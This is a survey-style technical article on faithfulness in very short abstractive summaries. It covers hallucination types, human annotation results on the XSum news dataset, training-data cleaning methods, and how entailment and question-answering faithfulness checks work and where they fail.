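# Extreme compression and faithfulness in abstractive summarization

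## What a very short summary has to do

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its most important information. The earliest systems date from the 1950s. For decades, most programs scored a document's sentences and printed the highest-scoring ones, as Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024) recount in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*. Later systems used neural networks to write summaries in new words, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write summaries on request.

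Many uses call for very short summaries. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, point to social media posts, subtitles and the text in app interfaces, where the length limit is strict. News publishers write a line or two about each article for search engines and social networks; Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, gathered 1.3 million articles with these summaries. Language models also write summaries for their own use. When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in at once, the model often replaces the earlier part with a summary. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, calls this compaction. In all these cases, a reader who sees only the summary cannot notice its errors.

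A small invented example makes the terms concrete. The source, meaning the document or documents that a summary condenses, reads:

> In a twelve-week trial of 212 adults with mild asthma, the drug cut night-time attacks by 18% compared with placebo. It did not help the 41 participants who smoked.

### Copying, rewriting and compression

An extractive summary copies sentences or passages from the source, while an abstractive summary uses new wording. An extractive program could copy the first sentence of the asthma text, which gives a 20-word summary that leaves out the smokers. If it copied the second sentence instead, a reader would learn that "it" did not help 41 people, but not what "it" was. The survey by Zhang, Yu and Zhang describes extractive summaries as inherently faithful but liable to be redundant or incoherent, and abstractive ones as more flexible and concise but liable to contain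 things the source does not support.

Copying whole sentences also limits how short a summary can be. The shortest sentence in the asthma text has nine words, so anything shorter requires trimming a sentence or writing a new one. In practice, extreme brevity therefore also requires rewriting, and it takes some care to separate the effects of brevity from those of rewriting.

The usual measure of brevity is the compression ratio: the number of words in the source divided by the number of words in the summary. A higher ratio means heavier compression. Articles in the Newsroom collection average about 659 words and their summaries about 27, a ratio of roughly 25, while the BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) collected for *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* come to about 19. The asthma source has only 29 words (counting a hyphenated word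 as one), so its ratios are much lower. Three possible summaries of it:

| Summary | Words | Compression ratio | Words taken from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one trial, the drug cut night-time asthma attacks by 18% versus placebo but did not help participants who smoked. | 20 | 1.45 | 17 |
| In one trial, the drug cut night-time asthma attacks overall. | 10 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Drug cuts asthma attacks | 4 | 7.25 | 3 |

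The last column follows Grusky and colleagues' coverage measure, the share of a summary's words that belong to words or phrases also found in the source. Coverage ranges from 85% for the longest summary to 75% for the headline. All three summaries are abstractive but borrow heavily from the source, and most real summaries also fall between pure copying and pure rewriting.

### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

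A summary is faithful if it contains nothing that the source does not state or imply. It is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source contains the information. A faithful summary that repeats an article's mistake is not factual. Summaries that are factual but not faithful are common in journalism. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's one-sentence summary correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, but a reader could not have learned the year from the article.

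The word "imply" in the definition means what logicians and language researchers call entailment. One text entails another if, whenever the first is true, the second must be true as well. Paraphrases pass this test, and so do inferences. For example, "Of the participants, 171 did not smoke" appears nowhere in the asthma source, but it follows from the two figures there. Checking is easiest one claim at a time, where a claim is the smallest statement in a summary that a reader can check on its own. The 20-word summary makes at least two claims, one about the 18% reduction and one about the smokers, and the headline makes one. A study that counts summaries with any error can therefore find a different error rate from a study that counts wrong claims, even if both use the same texts.

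A hallucination is a part of a summary that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues sort hallucinations by where the material came from:

- An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the source. Example: "The drug cut night-time attacks by 18% in the 41 participants who smoked." Both numbers and the smokers come from the source, but the combination is wrong.
- An extrinsic hallucination brings in material from outside the source. Example: "The drug, an inhaled steroid, cut night-time attacks by 18%." There is nothing about steroids in the source.

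If the steroid is real, the sentence is factual but still unfaithful, and whether that is a fault is disputed. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus in the field, and took the lenient view that additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary. This view has some merit, since a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. But the strict standard, which rejects even true additions, is easier to apply, because a checker needs only the source and the summary and does not have to find out whether the additions are true.

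### Leaving out is not the same as getting wrong

Every summary leaves things out, and omission alone does not make a summary unfaithful. A summary is unfaithful when its wording overstates or changes what the source supports. The 20-word and 10-word summaries of the asthma trial are faithful, even though the shorter one leaves out the size of the effect and the smokers. Three of the headline's four words come straight from the source, but the headline is still unfaithful.

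Deleting words sometimes changes the claim that is left. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, treats dropped qualifiers as a separate type of error. In its example, a statement that one company "may acquire" another becomes, after shortening, a statement that it "will acquire" it.

Omission can also do harm even when every remaining word is accurate. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) finds that a decision-maker working from a summary of a quarterly filing or earnings call can reach a different decision from the one the full source supports. The paper attributes this to the lack of a single correct summary for a long financial document, since different summaries select different evidence and all of them may be fluent and plausible. According to *Facts as First Class Objects*, compression first discards exact figures, edge cases and exceptions to general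 rules, and the 41 smokers are one such exception.

For these reasons it is better to score faithfulness and completeness separately. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, had eight systems summarize 150 documents, including news stories, government reports, medical papers and meeting transcripts. Human annotators marked each summary sentence that contained an error, which gave a faithfulness score. The completeness score measured how many of a document's key facts a reader could infer from the summary. On the English documents, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and its smaller open model Gemma 2 were nearly level on faithfulness, at 86% and 87%, but scored 55% and 37% on completeness. Even the most faithful system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 89%, covered only about half of the key facts. These models date from 2024 and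 scores will have changed since, but the results show why a faithfulness score cannot replace a completeness score, or the reverse.

### How a summarizer learns and picks words

Before general-purpose chat models, the standard way to build an abstractive summarizer was to take a pretrained language model and train it further on many articles, each with a human-written summary. Researchers use this human text, called the reference summary, both to train systems and to score their output. Given the source and the opening words of the reference, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the next one. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the probability of the word the human writer used, by maximizing log p(sᵢ | D; θ), where D is the source and sᵢ is the i-th word of the summary.

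That formula does not depend on whether D supports sᵢ. Maynez and colleagues also note that the objective does not necessarily reward a faithful model. If journalists' summaries often include a year that the article lacks, the model learns to add years that are not in the article.

Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's word probabilities into text. The simplest method takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search extends several partial summaries at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability; Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, kept ten for one of their systems. Sampling draws the next word at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely words, and it also affects length. When Retkowski and Waibel asked a small version of Meta's Llama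 3 for 50-word summaries with a plain prompt, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the average length only from 51 to 55 words, but the standard deviation more than doubled, from 11 words to 24. Some models don't let users adjust such settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects them, so *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used the provider's defaults.

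### What general-purpose models changed

A current general-purpose model learns to summarize from many kinds of text rather than one dataset. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, reference works, source code and many other sources, plus synthetic data that may include examples of following instructions. That mixture surely includes summaries, but the model's summarizing style does not come from any single newsroom.

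In an early comparison, Goyal and colleagues tested BRIO, an older kind of summarizer, against GPT-3, which worked from a written instruction alone. One version of BRIO was trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories and another on BBC stories. When the first version summarized recent CNN articles, 12% of the words in its summaries were absent from the article. When the second summarized BBC articles, the figure was 25%. For GPT-3, it was 16% on both sets of articles. GPT-3 also wrote the requested number of sentences in 98% of cases.

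A sentence count only loosely limits length, however. In Retkowski and Waibel's tests, when asked for one sentence, Llama 3 almost always produced one, but it averaged 50 words, about twice the length of a typical Newsroom summary. Word limits are harder to meet, though much depends on how the user phrases them. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on targets from 16 to 8,192 words and found that most met short targets reasonably well but did badly on long ones. An upper limit was far easier to meet than an exact count. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o averaged 97 for "at most" instructions and 49 for "equal to".

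The newer models in two 2026 studies kept to short length limits with little trouble, although neither study used summaries. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, had eight models answer contested political questions in at most 50 words, and each model's average answer was between 36 and 49 words long. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), which studied written aesthetic critiques, GPT-5.5 and two open models always stayed within the requested word range, while three weaker models did so less than half the time.

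A summary that obeys a length limit can still be unfaithful. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts unsupported content among the main obstacles to using summarizers built on large language models in practice. But length control does help researchers study the problem, because they can now ask the same model for summaries of the same source at several lengths and compare them. With the older systems, a one-sentence summary usually came from a model trained on one publisher's one-sentence summaries, so the effects of brevity were hard to separate from that publisher's style.

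A short summary may also have to cover several documents, or several facts in a single sentence. *From Tokens to Semantics* gives an example of how that can fail. A bank expands its equities desk in London and opens a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A summarizer merges the two into one sentence about expansion in both cities, which wrongly implies that the equities business has a Frankfurt office.

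Do summaries contain more errors when they must be very short, or when they must cover several items together? And what reduces errors: copying more from the source, restricting the words the decoder may choose, or generating several candidates and keeping the best-supported one?

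## What human judges found in one-sentence news summaries

Much of the evidence from human judges on very short summaries comes from XSum (short for "extreme summarization"), a dataset of 226,711 BBC news articles from 2010 to 2017. BBC articles often open with a sentence that introduces the story, typically written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues removed this sentence from each article and used it as the reference summary, with the rest of the article as the source. On average, an article has 431 words and its summary has 23.

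The dataset was designed so that copying sentences from the article would not work. About 36% of the words in the reference summaries, and 83% of the two-word sequences, do not appear in the article. Even a program that could look at the reference and pick the article sentence closest to it would score only 30 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap with the reference. But a word missing from the article may be a harmless paraphrase or an invention, and counting words cannot distinguish the two, so human readers have to judge.

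### 500 articles, five summaries each

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the part of XSum that is set aside for testing. For each article they had the journalist's sentence and the output of four systems, all of which had trained on XSum:

- PtGen, a recurrent neural network that can copy words from the article as well as choose them from a fixed vocabulary.
- TConvS2S, the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues built for XSum, which also uses an estimate of the article's topics.
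- TranS2S, a Transformer (the design behind current language models) whose parameters started out random.
- BertS2S, a Transformer whose parameters came from BERT, a Google model that had already learned from a large body of general text.

Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs. They marked every passage in the summary that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. The annotators agreed well on individual words, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.67 and 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

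In a second round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true anyway. A summary passed only if they found support for everything in it. Maynez and colleagues left the journalists' sentences out of this round because they presumed them true. The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer. One summary can contain both types of hallucination.

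| Writer | Either type | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 75.3 | 63.3 | 19.9 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 71.5 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 79.3 | 68.1 | 19.1 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 73.1 | 64.1 | 16.9 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| Journalists | 76.9 | 73.1 | 7.4 | 23.1 | not checked |

About three in four summaries from each system contained a hallucination, as did about three in four of the journalists' sentences. The journalists did better only on intrinsic errors, which they made less than half as often as any system.

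These are low estimates, because a summary was cleared if even one annotator dissented. The second round covered 1,869 of the systems' 2,000 summaries (93%), apparently because one annotator's mark was enough to include a summary. Under the unanimity rule, the figure is about 77%.

Most of the systems' additions were false. Only 7.8% of BertS2S's summaries were unfaithful but true, the best result of the four systems. Maynez and colleagues say that over 90% of BertS2S's hallucinations were erroneous, but their table gives 89% for BertS2S and 93% for the four systems together. These figures include a few disputed cases, since a summary counted as true only when all three annotators agreed. Even so, it is hard to defend these additions as useful background knowledge.

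PtGen, the copying system, had the fewest summaries with extrinsic errors and the most with intrinsic ones. That makes sense, because copying supplies words from the article but not the relations between them. In the article about the London mayoral race, the Conservative candidate Zac Goldsmith hoped to win over supporters of UKIP, another party. PtGen's summary referred to "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", while BertS2S correctly wrote that Goldsmith would contest the election.

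The percentages differ little, though, and Maynez and colleagues report no significant difference between the two systems on either type of error. The systems differed more clearly in the amount of extrinsic text. PtGen's extrinsic passages averaged 8.5 words and BertS2S's 6.1, so annotators marked about 30% more words in PtGen's output even though slightly fewer of its summaries contained any. BertS2S's extrinsic additions were also true more often, in 6.6% of its summaries compared with 2.2% of PtGen's.

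Both intrinsic and extrinsic errors persisted in a stronger pretrained model. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, inspected 100 XSum summaries from BART, a later system than BertS2S. Of the errors they found, 60% were extrinsic and 40% were intrinsic. They attributed most of the intrinsic errors to the model combining facts from distant parts of an article.

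### Facts that only the opening sentence had

Of the reference summaries, 73.1% contain material from outside the source, but the journalists did not make it up. The first sentence of a news story tends to give the full name, the year or the place, and the rest of the article can then leave them out. Removing that sentence to use it as the summary sometimes removes the source's only mention of a fact. Some of the intrinsic errors in these summaries are also harmless. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two, so a journalist who writes "President Obama" adds something the article does not state.

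Because training rewards such details even where the article lacks them, systems learn to supply them. A system can learn that a BBC sentence about a football transfer usually includes a first name and a contract length, even though it cannot learn the missing facts themselves. In an example from *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the journalist wrote that Walsall had signed Luke Leahy from Falkirk on a two-year contract. Versions of the paper's summarizers called the player Paddy, Liam, Declan and Conor, and one gave him a three-year deal.

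Medical summaries show the same pattern. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, used expert summaries of medical abstracts. Some of these summaries include a statement that the evidence is current to a certain date, but the date is not in the abstracts. Models trained on these pairs learned to write the phrase and filled in wrong dates.

The usual loss function heavily penalizes a model for ignoring references it cannot predict, as Kang and Hashimoto (2020) explain in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*. The loss on a reference is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to it. As p approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, so a small number of unpredictable references can shift the whole model's predictions toward them. In one of their examples, from a dataset of news headlines called Gigaword, the headline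 says that a Microsoft product is available "Thursday", but the source text doesn't mention a day. A model that gives this headline a high probability will also add days of the week to other headlines. Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% included facts that were not in the source.

### Cleaning the training data

If the references are the problem, one remedy is to stop training on the bad ones, but finding them is difficult. Kang and Hashimoto noticed that headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the source. Their method, loss truncation, first trains the model on all the data so that it learns to write fluently. It then tracks the losses on the most recent 10,000 examples and skips any example whose loss falls in the top fraction c. For headlines they set c to 0.6, so training skipped 60% of the data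 after the first phase.

They also sampled many headlines for each article and picked one from the tenth with the lowest loss. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Ratings averaged 3.79 for the combined method, 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search, and 3.63 for the human headlines. Since the method changed both the training and the choice of output, the gain over beam search cannot be credited to truncation alone.

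Truncation did less on XSum. Flores and Cohan counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a name, date or number missing from the source, and truncation lowered the rate by only about four percentage points. It had little effect because the loss on XSum was nearly the same for good and bad references. After one pass through the data, the loss averaged 0.049 for references with an unsupported name, date or number and 0.043 for the others, so no cutoff could separate them. Unsupported names and numbers were, if anything, easier for the model to predict than supported ones, perhaps partly because Flores and Cohan started from a model that had already learned to produce them from training on XSum.

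A more direct approach is to look for unsupported material in the training data. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), by researchers at Amazon Web Services and Columbia University, proposed removing training examples whose summaries contain names missing from the source. Flores and Cohan tried a similar filter, as did Narayan and colleagues (2021), who kept only examples whose reference summary had no name, date or number missing from the article.

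Goyal and Durrett kept the training examples but ignored unsupported words in the reference summaries. They flagged these words with a detector trained on 2,000 of the article-summary pairs that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. They then trained the summarizer to maximize Mᵢ log p(sᵢ | D; θ), where Mᵢ is 0 for a flagged word and 1 for any other, so it still learned from the rest of the sentence. Seven people judged each of the resulting summaries for 50 articles, and the score is the percentage of their judgments that were "factual".

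| Change to training on XSum | Tested by | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation | Flores and Cohan | Summaries with an unsupported name, date or number (lower is better) | 76.9% | 72.6% |
| Dropping references with such an item | Flores and Cohan | Same | 76.9% | 69.3% |
| Loss truncation | Goyal and Durrett | "Factual" judgments | 37.4% | 39.1% |
| Hiding unsupported words | Goyal and Durrett | Same | 37.4% | 46.5% |
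| Keeping only fully supported references | Narayan and colleagues, 2021 | Human faithfulness rating, 1 to 5, on articles whose own reference fails the filter | 3.15 | 3.37 |

All of these changes helped, but none came close to solving the problem, and some of the gains are small enough to be noise. Flores and Cohan also ran a variant that deletes only the offending sentence from a reference. Every XSum reference is one sentence long, so this is the same as dropping the whole example, yet the two runs ended at 70.0% and 69.3%. That gap is presumably due to chance alone. The result in the last row of the table is also not statistically significant.

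*Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) provides the clearest evidence that unsupported references cause errors. The researchers sorted XSum's training data into about 50,000 clean examples and 150,000 doubtful ones, then mixed them in different proportions while keeping the total size the same. When models trained on more doubtful examples, fewer of the names and other entities in their summaries were factual, but the summaries overlapped more with the references. Choosing models by overlap alone would therefore have favored the less accurate ones.

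The share of XSum that counts as clean depends on the filter. The 2021 filter by Narayan and colleagues kept 62,700 of the 204,045 training examples, or 31%. Flores and Cohan applied much the same rule with different software and kept 54%. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) dropped the examples that scored in the bottom quarter on any of three automatic checkers, which left 58%.

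Cleaning the references also does not restore the facts missing from the article. Narayan and colleagues split the XSum test articles by whether the journalist's sentence used names, dates or numbers that were not in the article. A summarizer trained on all of XSum scored 4.20 out of 5 for faithfulness on articles whose references did not, and 3.15 on the others. That gap is about five times the largest gain the same summarizer got from the filter. This suggests that some articles, with their first sentence removed, tend to lead any system that has learned to write in the BBC's style to make up facts.

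A model can also learn to add unsupported details before anyone trains it to summarize. Developers usually join pretraining documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, which splits many documents. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an article about an earthquake. The part that gives the time of the quake falls in one sequence and a summary that mentions Monday morning falls in the next, so the model is trained to produce a detail that isn't in its input. The paper's method fits whole documents into sequences and splits only those too long for one. With models of up to 13 billion parameters, this reduced hallucination relative to a given text by up to 58.3%.

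### Models that never trained on XSum

A model that works from an instruction has not specialized in the BBC's habits by training on these pairs of articles and sentences, so its results on the same articles help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the training data. Goyal and colleagues found that people strongly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of models trained on summarization datasets, and that GPT-3 avoided the poor factuality associated with such training.

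In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked language models to summarize 100 XSum articles in one sentence each. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful. The journalists' sentences averaged 0.37, and Pegasus, a strong summarizer trained on XSum, averaged 0.57. Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions, averaged 0.97. A much smaller model with the same kind of extra training, probably about 350 million parameters, averaged 0.81.

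Zhang and colleagues then showed each model five XSum articles with their reference summaries before asking for a new one. Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77, and that of the largest GPT-3 without instruction training fell from 0.80 to 0.69. The models' parameters, the article and the instruction were unchanged, so the five examples were enough to bring back a good part of the problem. The examples made the writing more like a BBC introduction, which also had a benefit. Raters scored the coherence of Instruct Davinci's sentences at 4.83 out of 5 with the examples and 4.41 without them.

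On XSum, systems whose summaries were closer to the journalists' sentences tended to get lower faithfulness ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.27. The correlation is weak, but it should be positive if closeness to the journalists' sentences measures quality.

The 0.97 is not directly comparable to the roughly 25% of summaries that Maynez and colleagues found faithful. Crowd workers who give a yes or no are probably more lenient than trained annotators who mark individual words. They accepted 37% of the journalists' sentences, while the trained annotators had accepted 23%. Instruct Davinci's summaries may also have been longer than the typical XSum reference of 23 words, since Llama 3's single sentences averaged 50 words in Retkowski and Waibel's tests. Zhang and colleagues also found that Instruct Davinci mostly joined copied segments and paraphrased much less often than freelance writers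 did. Still, the gap between 0.97 and 0.57 within one study is far too large to attribute to the raters.

Those models are now several generations old, and newer work on XSum relies more on machine judges. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) had language models summarize XSum articles from an instruction alone and used GPT-4o to label whether each summary contained any hallucination. Three team members labelled about 100 examples from each dataset as a check, and the team then chose the machine's labels because they were cheaper. Such labels are reasonable for testing hallucination detectors, but they can't replace human ratings of how often the newest models make errors. For XSum, those ratings would have to use the strict word-by-word method to be comparable with the 2020 results.

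### Why one length cannot settle the question

All the XSum summaries in the 2020 study were one sentence long, and its tables combine articles of every length, so the study cannot show whether heavier compression leads to more errors. Maynez and colleagues chose the dataset partly because single sentences are easier to annotate than longer summaries. They argued that if hallucination is a problem in one-sentence summaries, it must also be one in longer summaries, since "modeling longer-distance dependencies and discourse structures make the task harder".

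The claim that longer summaries would contain more hallucinations was argued rather than measured. It is plausible for the systems of the time, which did mix up who did what over long stretches of text. But it doesn't account for the room a longer summary has for qualifications that a short one must drop. The comparison also depends on how hallucinations are counted. If a single unsupported word makes a summary count as hallucinated, longer summaries will tend to look worse even if each of their claims is just as reliable.

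The XSum results show that a one-sentence limit does not by itself make a system err three times out of four. On the same kind of article, Instruct Davinci wrote single sentences that raters nearly always accepted, though adding five BBC examples to the prompt made its summaries noticeably worse. Much of the high error rate in the 2020 study seems to come from the sentences the systems learned to imitate.

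## How entailment and question-answering checks work

Marking every unsupported word by hand takes trained people and a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate it. An automatic faithfulness check scores a summary against its source. Unlike ROUGE, it needs no reference summary, which is an advantage on XSum, where most references are unfaithful.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier reads two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of three possibilities: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train these classifiers on large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled. To check a summary, they use the source as the premise, the summary as the hypothesis, and the probability of entailment as the score.

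*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example. The source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." Against the first source sentence, the classifier assigns 0.90 to contradiction and 0.03 to entailment. Against the second, it assigns 0.90 to neutral (neither entailment nor contradiction) and 0.08 to entailment. The highest entailment score is 0.08, so the check rejects the summary.

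Maynez and colleagues used a large version of BERT trained on Multi-NLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs, and gave it the whole BBC article as the premise. They noted that this was not ideal because the classifier had learned from single sentences. The classifier labelled 42% of BertS2S's summaries as entailed by the article, while human annotators judged 27% of them faithful.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier attempts that had worse results. One group used an entailment classifier to choose among candidate summaries and ended up with more errors than before. Another found that an off-the-shelf classifier identified whether a summary was faithful with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

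Shared vocabulary can mislead entailment classifiers. In an example from *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), the source sentence described hospital staff in Wrexham who were under pressure while ambulances waited outside, and the summary claimed that inspectors had rated a hospital ward in Wrexham "inadequate". The classifier gave a 73% probability that the source entailed the summary. Durmus and colleagues suspect that such classifiers learn shortcuts from their training data, such as treating overlapping words as a sign of entailment.

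### SummaC: comparing sentence with sentence

Laban and colleagues blamed the mismatch in length: classifiers that had learned from sentence pairs were reading whole documents. SummaC therefore splits the source into M sentences and the summary into N sentences, and runs the classifier on every pair. This gives a matrix in which E_ij is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j. For each summary sentence, SummaC keeps the highest probability in its column, and then averages these over the summary:

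score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E_ij

Their worked example has four source sentences and three summary sentences:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Best match** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

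The score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. It would be 0.985 without the third summary sentence, which has no support. When given the whole document and the whole summary at once, the same classifier missed the error and gave an entailment probability of 0.91. A reader can also use the matrix to see which sentence to distrust.

With a one-sentence summary, N is 1 and there is nothing to average. The score is just the highest number in a single column, so one source sentence has to support the entire summary. Very short summaries often don't work that way, because they pack facts from several places into one sentence. Consider an invented source, with made-up but plausible probabilities, and the summary "In a twelve-week trial of 212 adults with mild asthma, the drug cut night-time attacks by 18%":

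| Source sentence | What it does not support | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|
| The trial ran for twelve weeks. | The participants and the result | 0.02 |
| It enrolled 212 adults with mild asthma. | The duration and the result | 0.03 |
| The drug cut night-time attacks by 18%. | The duration and the participants | 0.20 |

The summary is completely faithful, but its score is 0.20. The classifier judges every pair correctly, since no single sentence entails the summary. A false version claiming a cut of 81% would also score low, so the check would hardly separate the two. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It is likely to come up often on XSum, where Durmus and colleagues found no reference sentence that took its wording from a single article sentence.

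The test results fit this explanation. Laban and colleagues gathered six sets of summaries with human labels, including XSumFaith, the annotations by Maynez and colleagues. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a check accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Guessing at random or giving the same answer every time scores 50%. Balanced accuracy matters on XSumFaith because only 10% of its summaries count as faithful under the labelling that Laban and colleagues used, so a check that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time.

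SummaC's balanced accuracy was 84% on one set of CNN and Daily Mail summaries but 58.4% on XSumFaith, its lowest result across the six sets. A much cruder program, which only looks for names in the summary that are missing from the source, reached 63.3% on XSumFaith.

Laban and colleagues also built a version called SummaCConv that uses the whole column rather than its maximum. It sorts the probabilities in a column into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score. In principle, this can pick up partial support from several sentences. SummaCConv reached 66.4% on XSumFaith, but Fabbri and colleagues got only 60.9% with it on the same dataset, so gaps of a few points mean little. Pairing each summary sentence with blocks of two neighbouring source sentences barely changed the average over all six sets, from 74.4% to 74.7%, and such blocks don't help when the facts come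 from opposite ends of an article.

Sentence-level entailment is still in use. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used a small classifier to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It tested each summary sentence as a hypothesis, with the entire trial record as the premise. This avoids the problem with fused sentences but brings back long premises, which can mislead a classifier trained on short ones.

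### Questions generated from the summary

Question-answering checks rest on a different idea. If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, turned this into a metric called QAGS, which works in four steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
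2. A language model trained on news questions writes questions that those phrases would answer. QAGS generates 100 questions, drops the poor ones and keeps the 20 most probable.
3. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. It can also return "unanswerable".
4. QAGS compares each pair of answers by word overlap and averages the results.

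The overlap measure, F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. In one example, the article and summary are about a rugby match, and one question is who scored their first try of the season. The answer from the summary is "Kevin Sinfield", but the answer from the article is "Joel Moon", so the F1 is 0. A question about Ryan Hall cannot be answered from the article and also scores 0, while a question about a run of six matches gets the same answer from both texts and scores 1. The summary's average score over these three questions would be 0.33.

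FEQA, the metric by Durmus and colleagues, skips one of these steps. It hides a name or noun phrase in the summary, writes a question for which the hidden phrase is the answer, and has a model answer the question from the source. For example, hiding "1958" in "Sally was born in 1958" gives the question "When was Sally born?" The score is the average F1 between the hidden phrases and the answers from the source.

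Either method can handle the asthma summary that SummaC rejects. Separate questions cover the trial's length, the number of participants and the size of the effect, and each can be answered from a different source sentence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the method is also good at catching summaries that wrongly merge two sentences, because the same question will have different answers in the summary and the source.

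But question-answering checks have more steps that can fail. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's question-answer pairs by hand. About 94% of the questions were sound, but the question-answering model behaved correctly on only 78%. Most of its errors were answering an unanswerable question or wrongly declaring a question unanswerable. Scoring by word overlap also penalizes correct answers that are worded differently. The F1 between "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" is 0.4 if every word counts, although both name the same person.

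A deeper problem is that a question can include the summary's error as a premise. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, one of their systems wrote that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed. The answer found in the article was also "coal", so the unfaithful summary passed. The check tested only the word "coal", not whether a mine had collapsed.

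Question-answering checks are also slow. When Laban and colleagues timed several methods on the same hardware, FEQA processed 34 documents per minute and the later QuestEval processed 23, while SummaC processed about 430.

### Which scores agreed with people

Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' judgments of the XSum summaries. They used Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 0 when the rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

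| Score | Compares the summary with | Correlation with "faithful" | Correlation with "factual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The article | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | The journalist's sentence | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | The journalist's sentence | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-2 | The journalist's sentence | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | The journalist's sentence | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Question answering | The article | 0.044 | 0.027 |

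ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that two texts share, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore is similar to ROUGE but matches words by meaning rather than spelling. Entailment did best by a wide margin, but its correlation of 0.431 is only moderate, and too low to trust the score on any single summary. Question answering was surprisingly close to useless.

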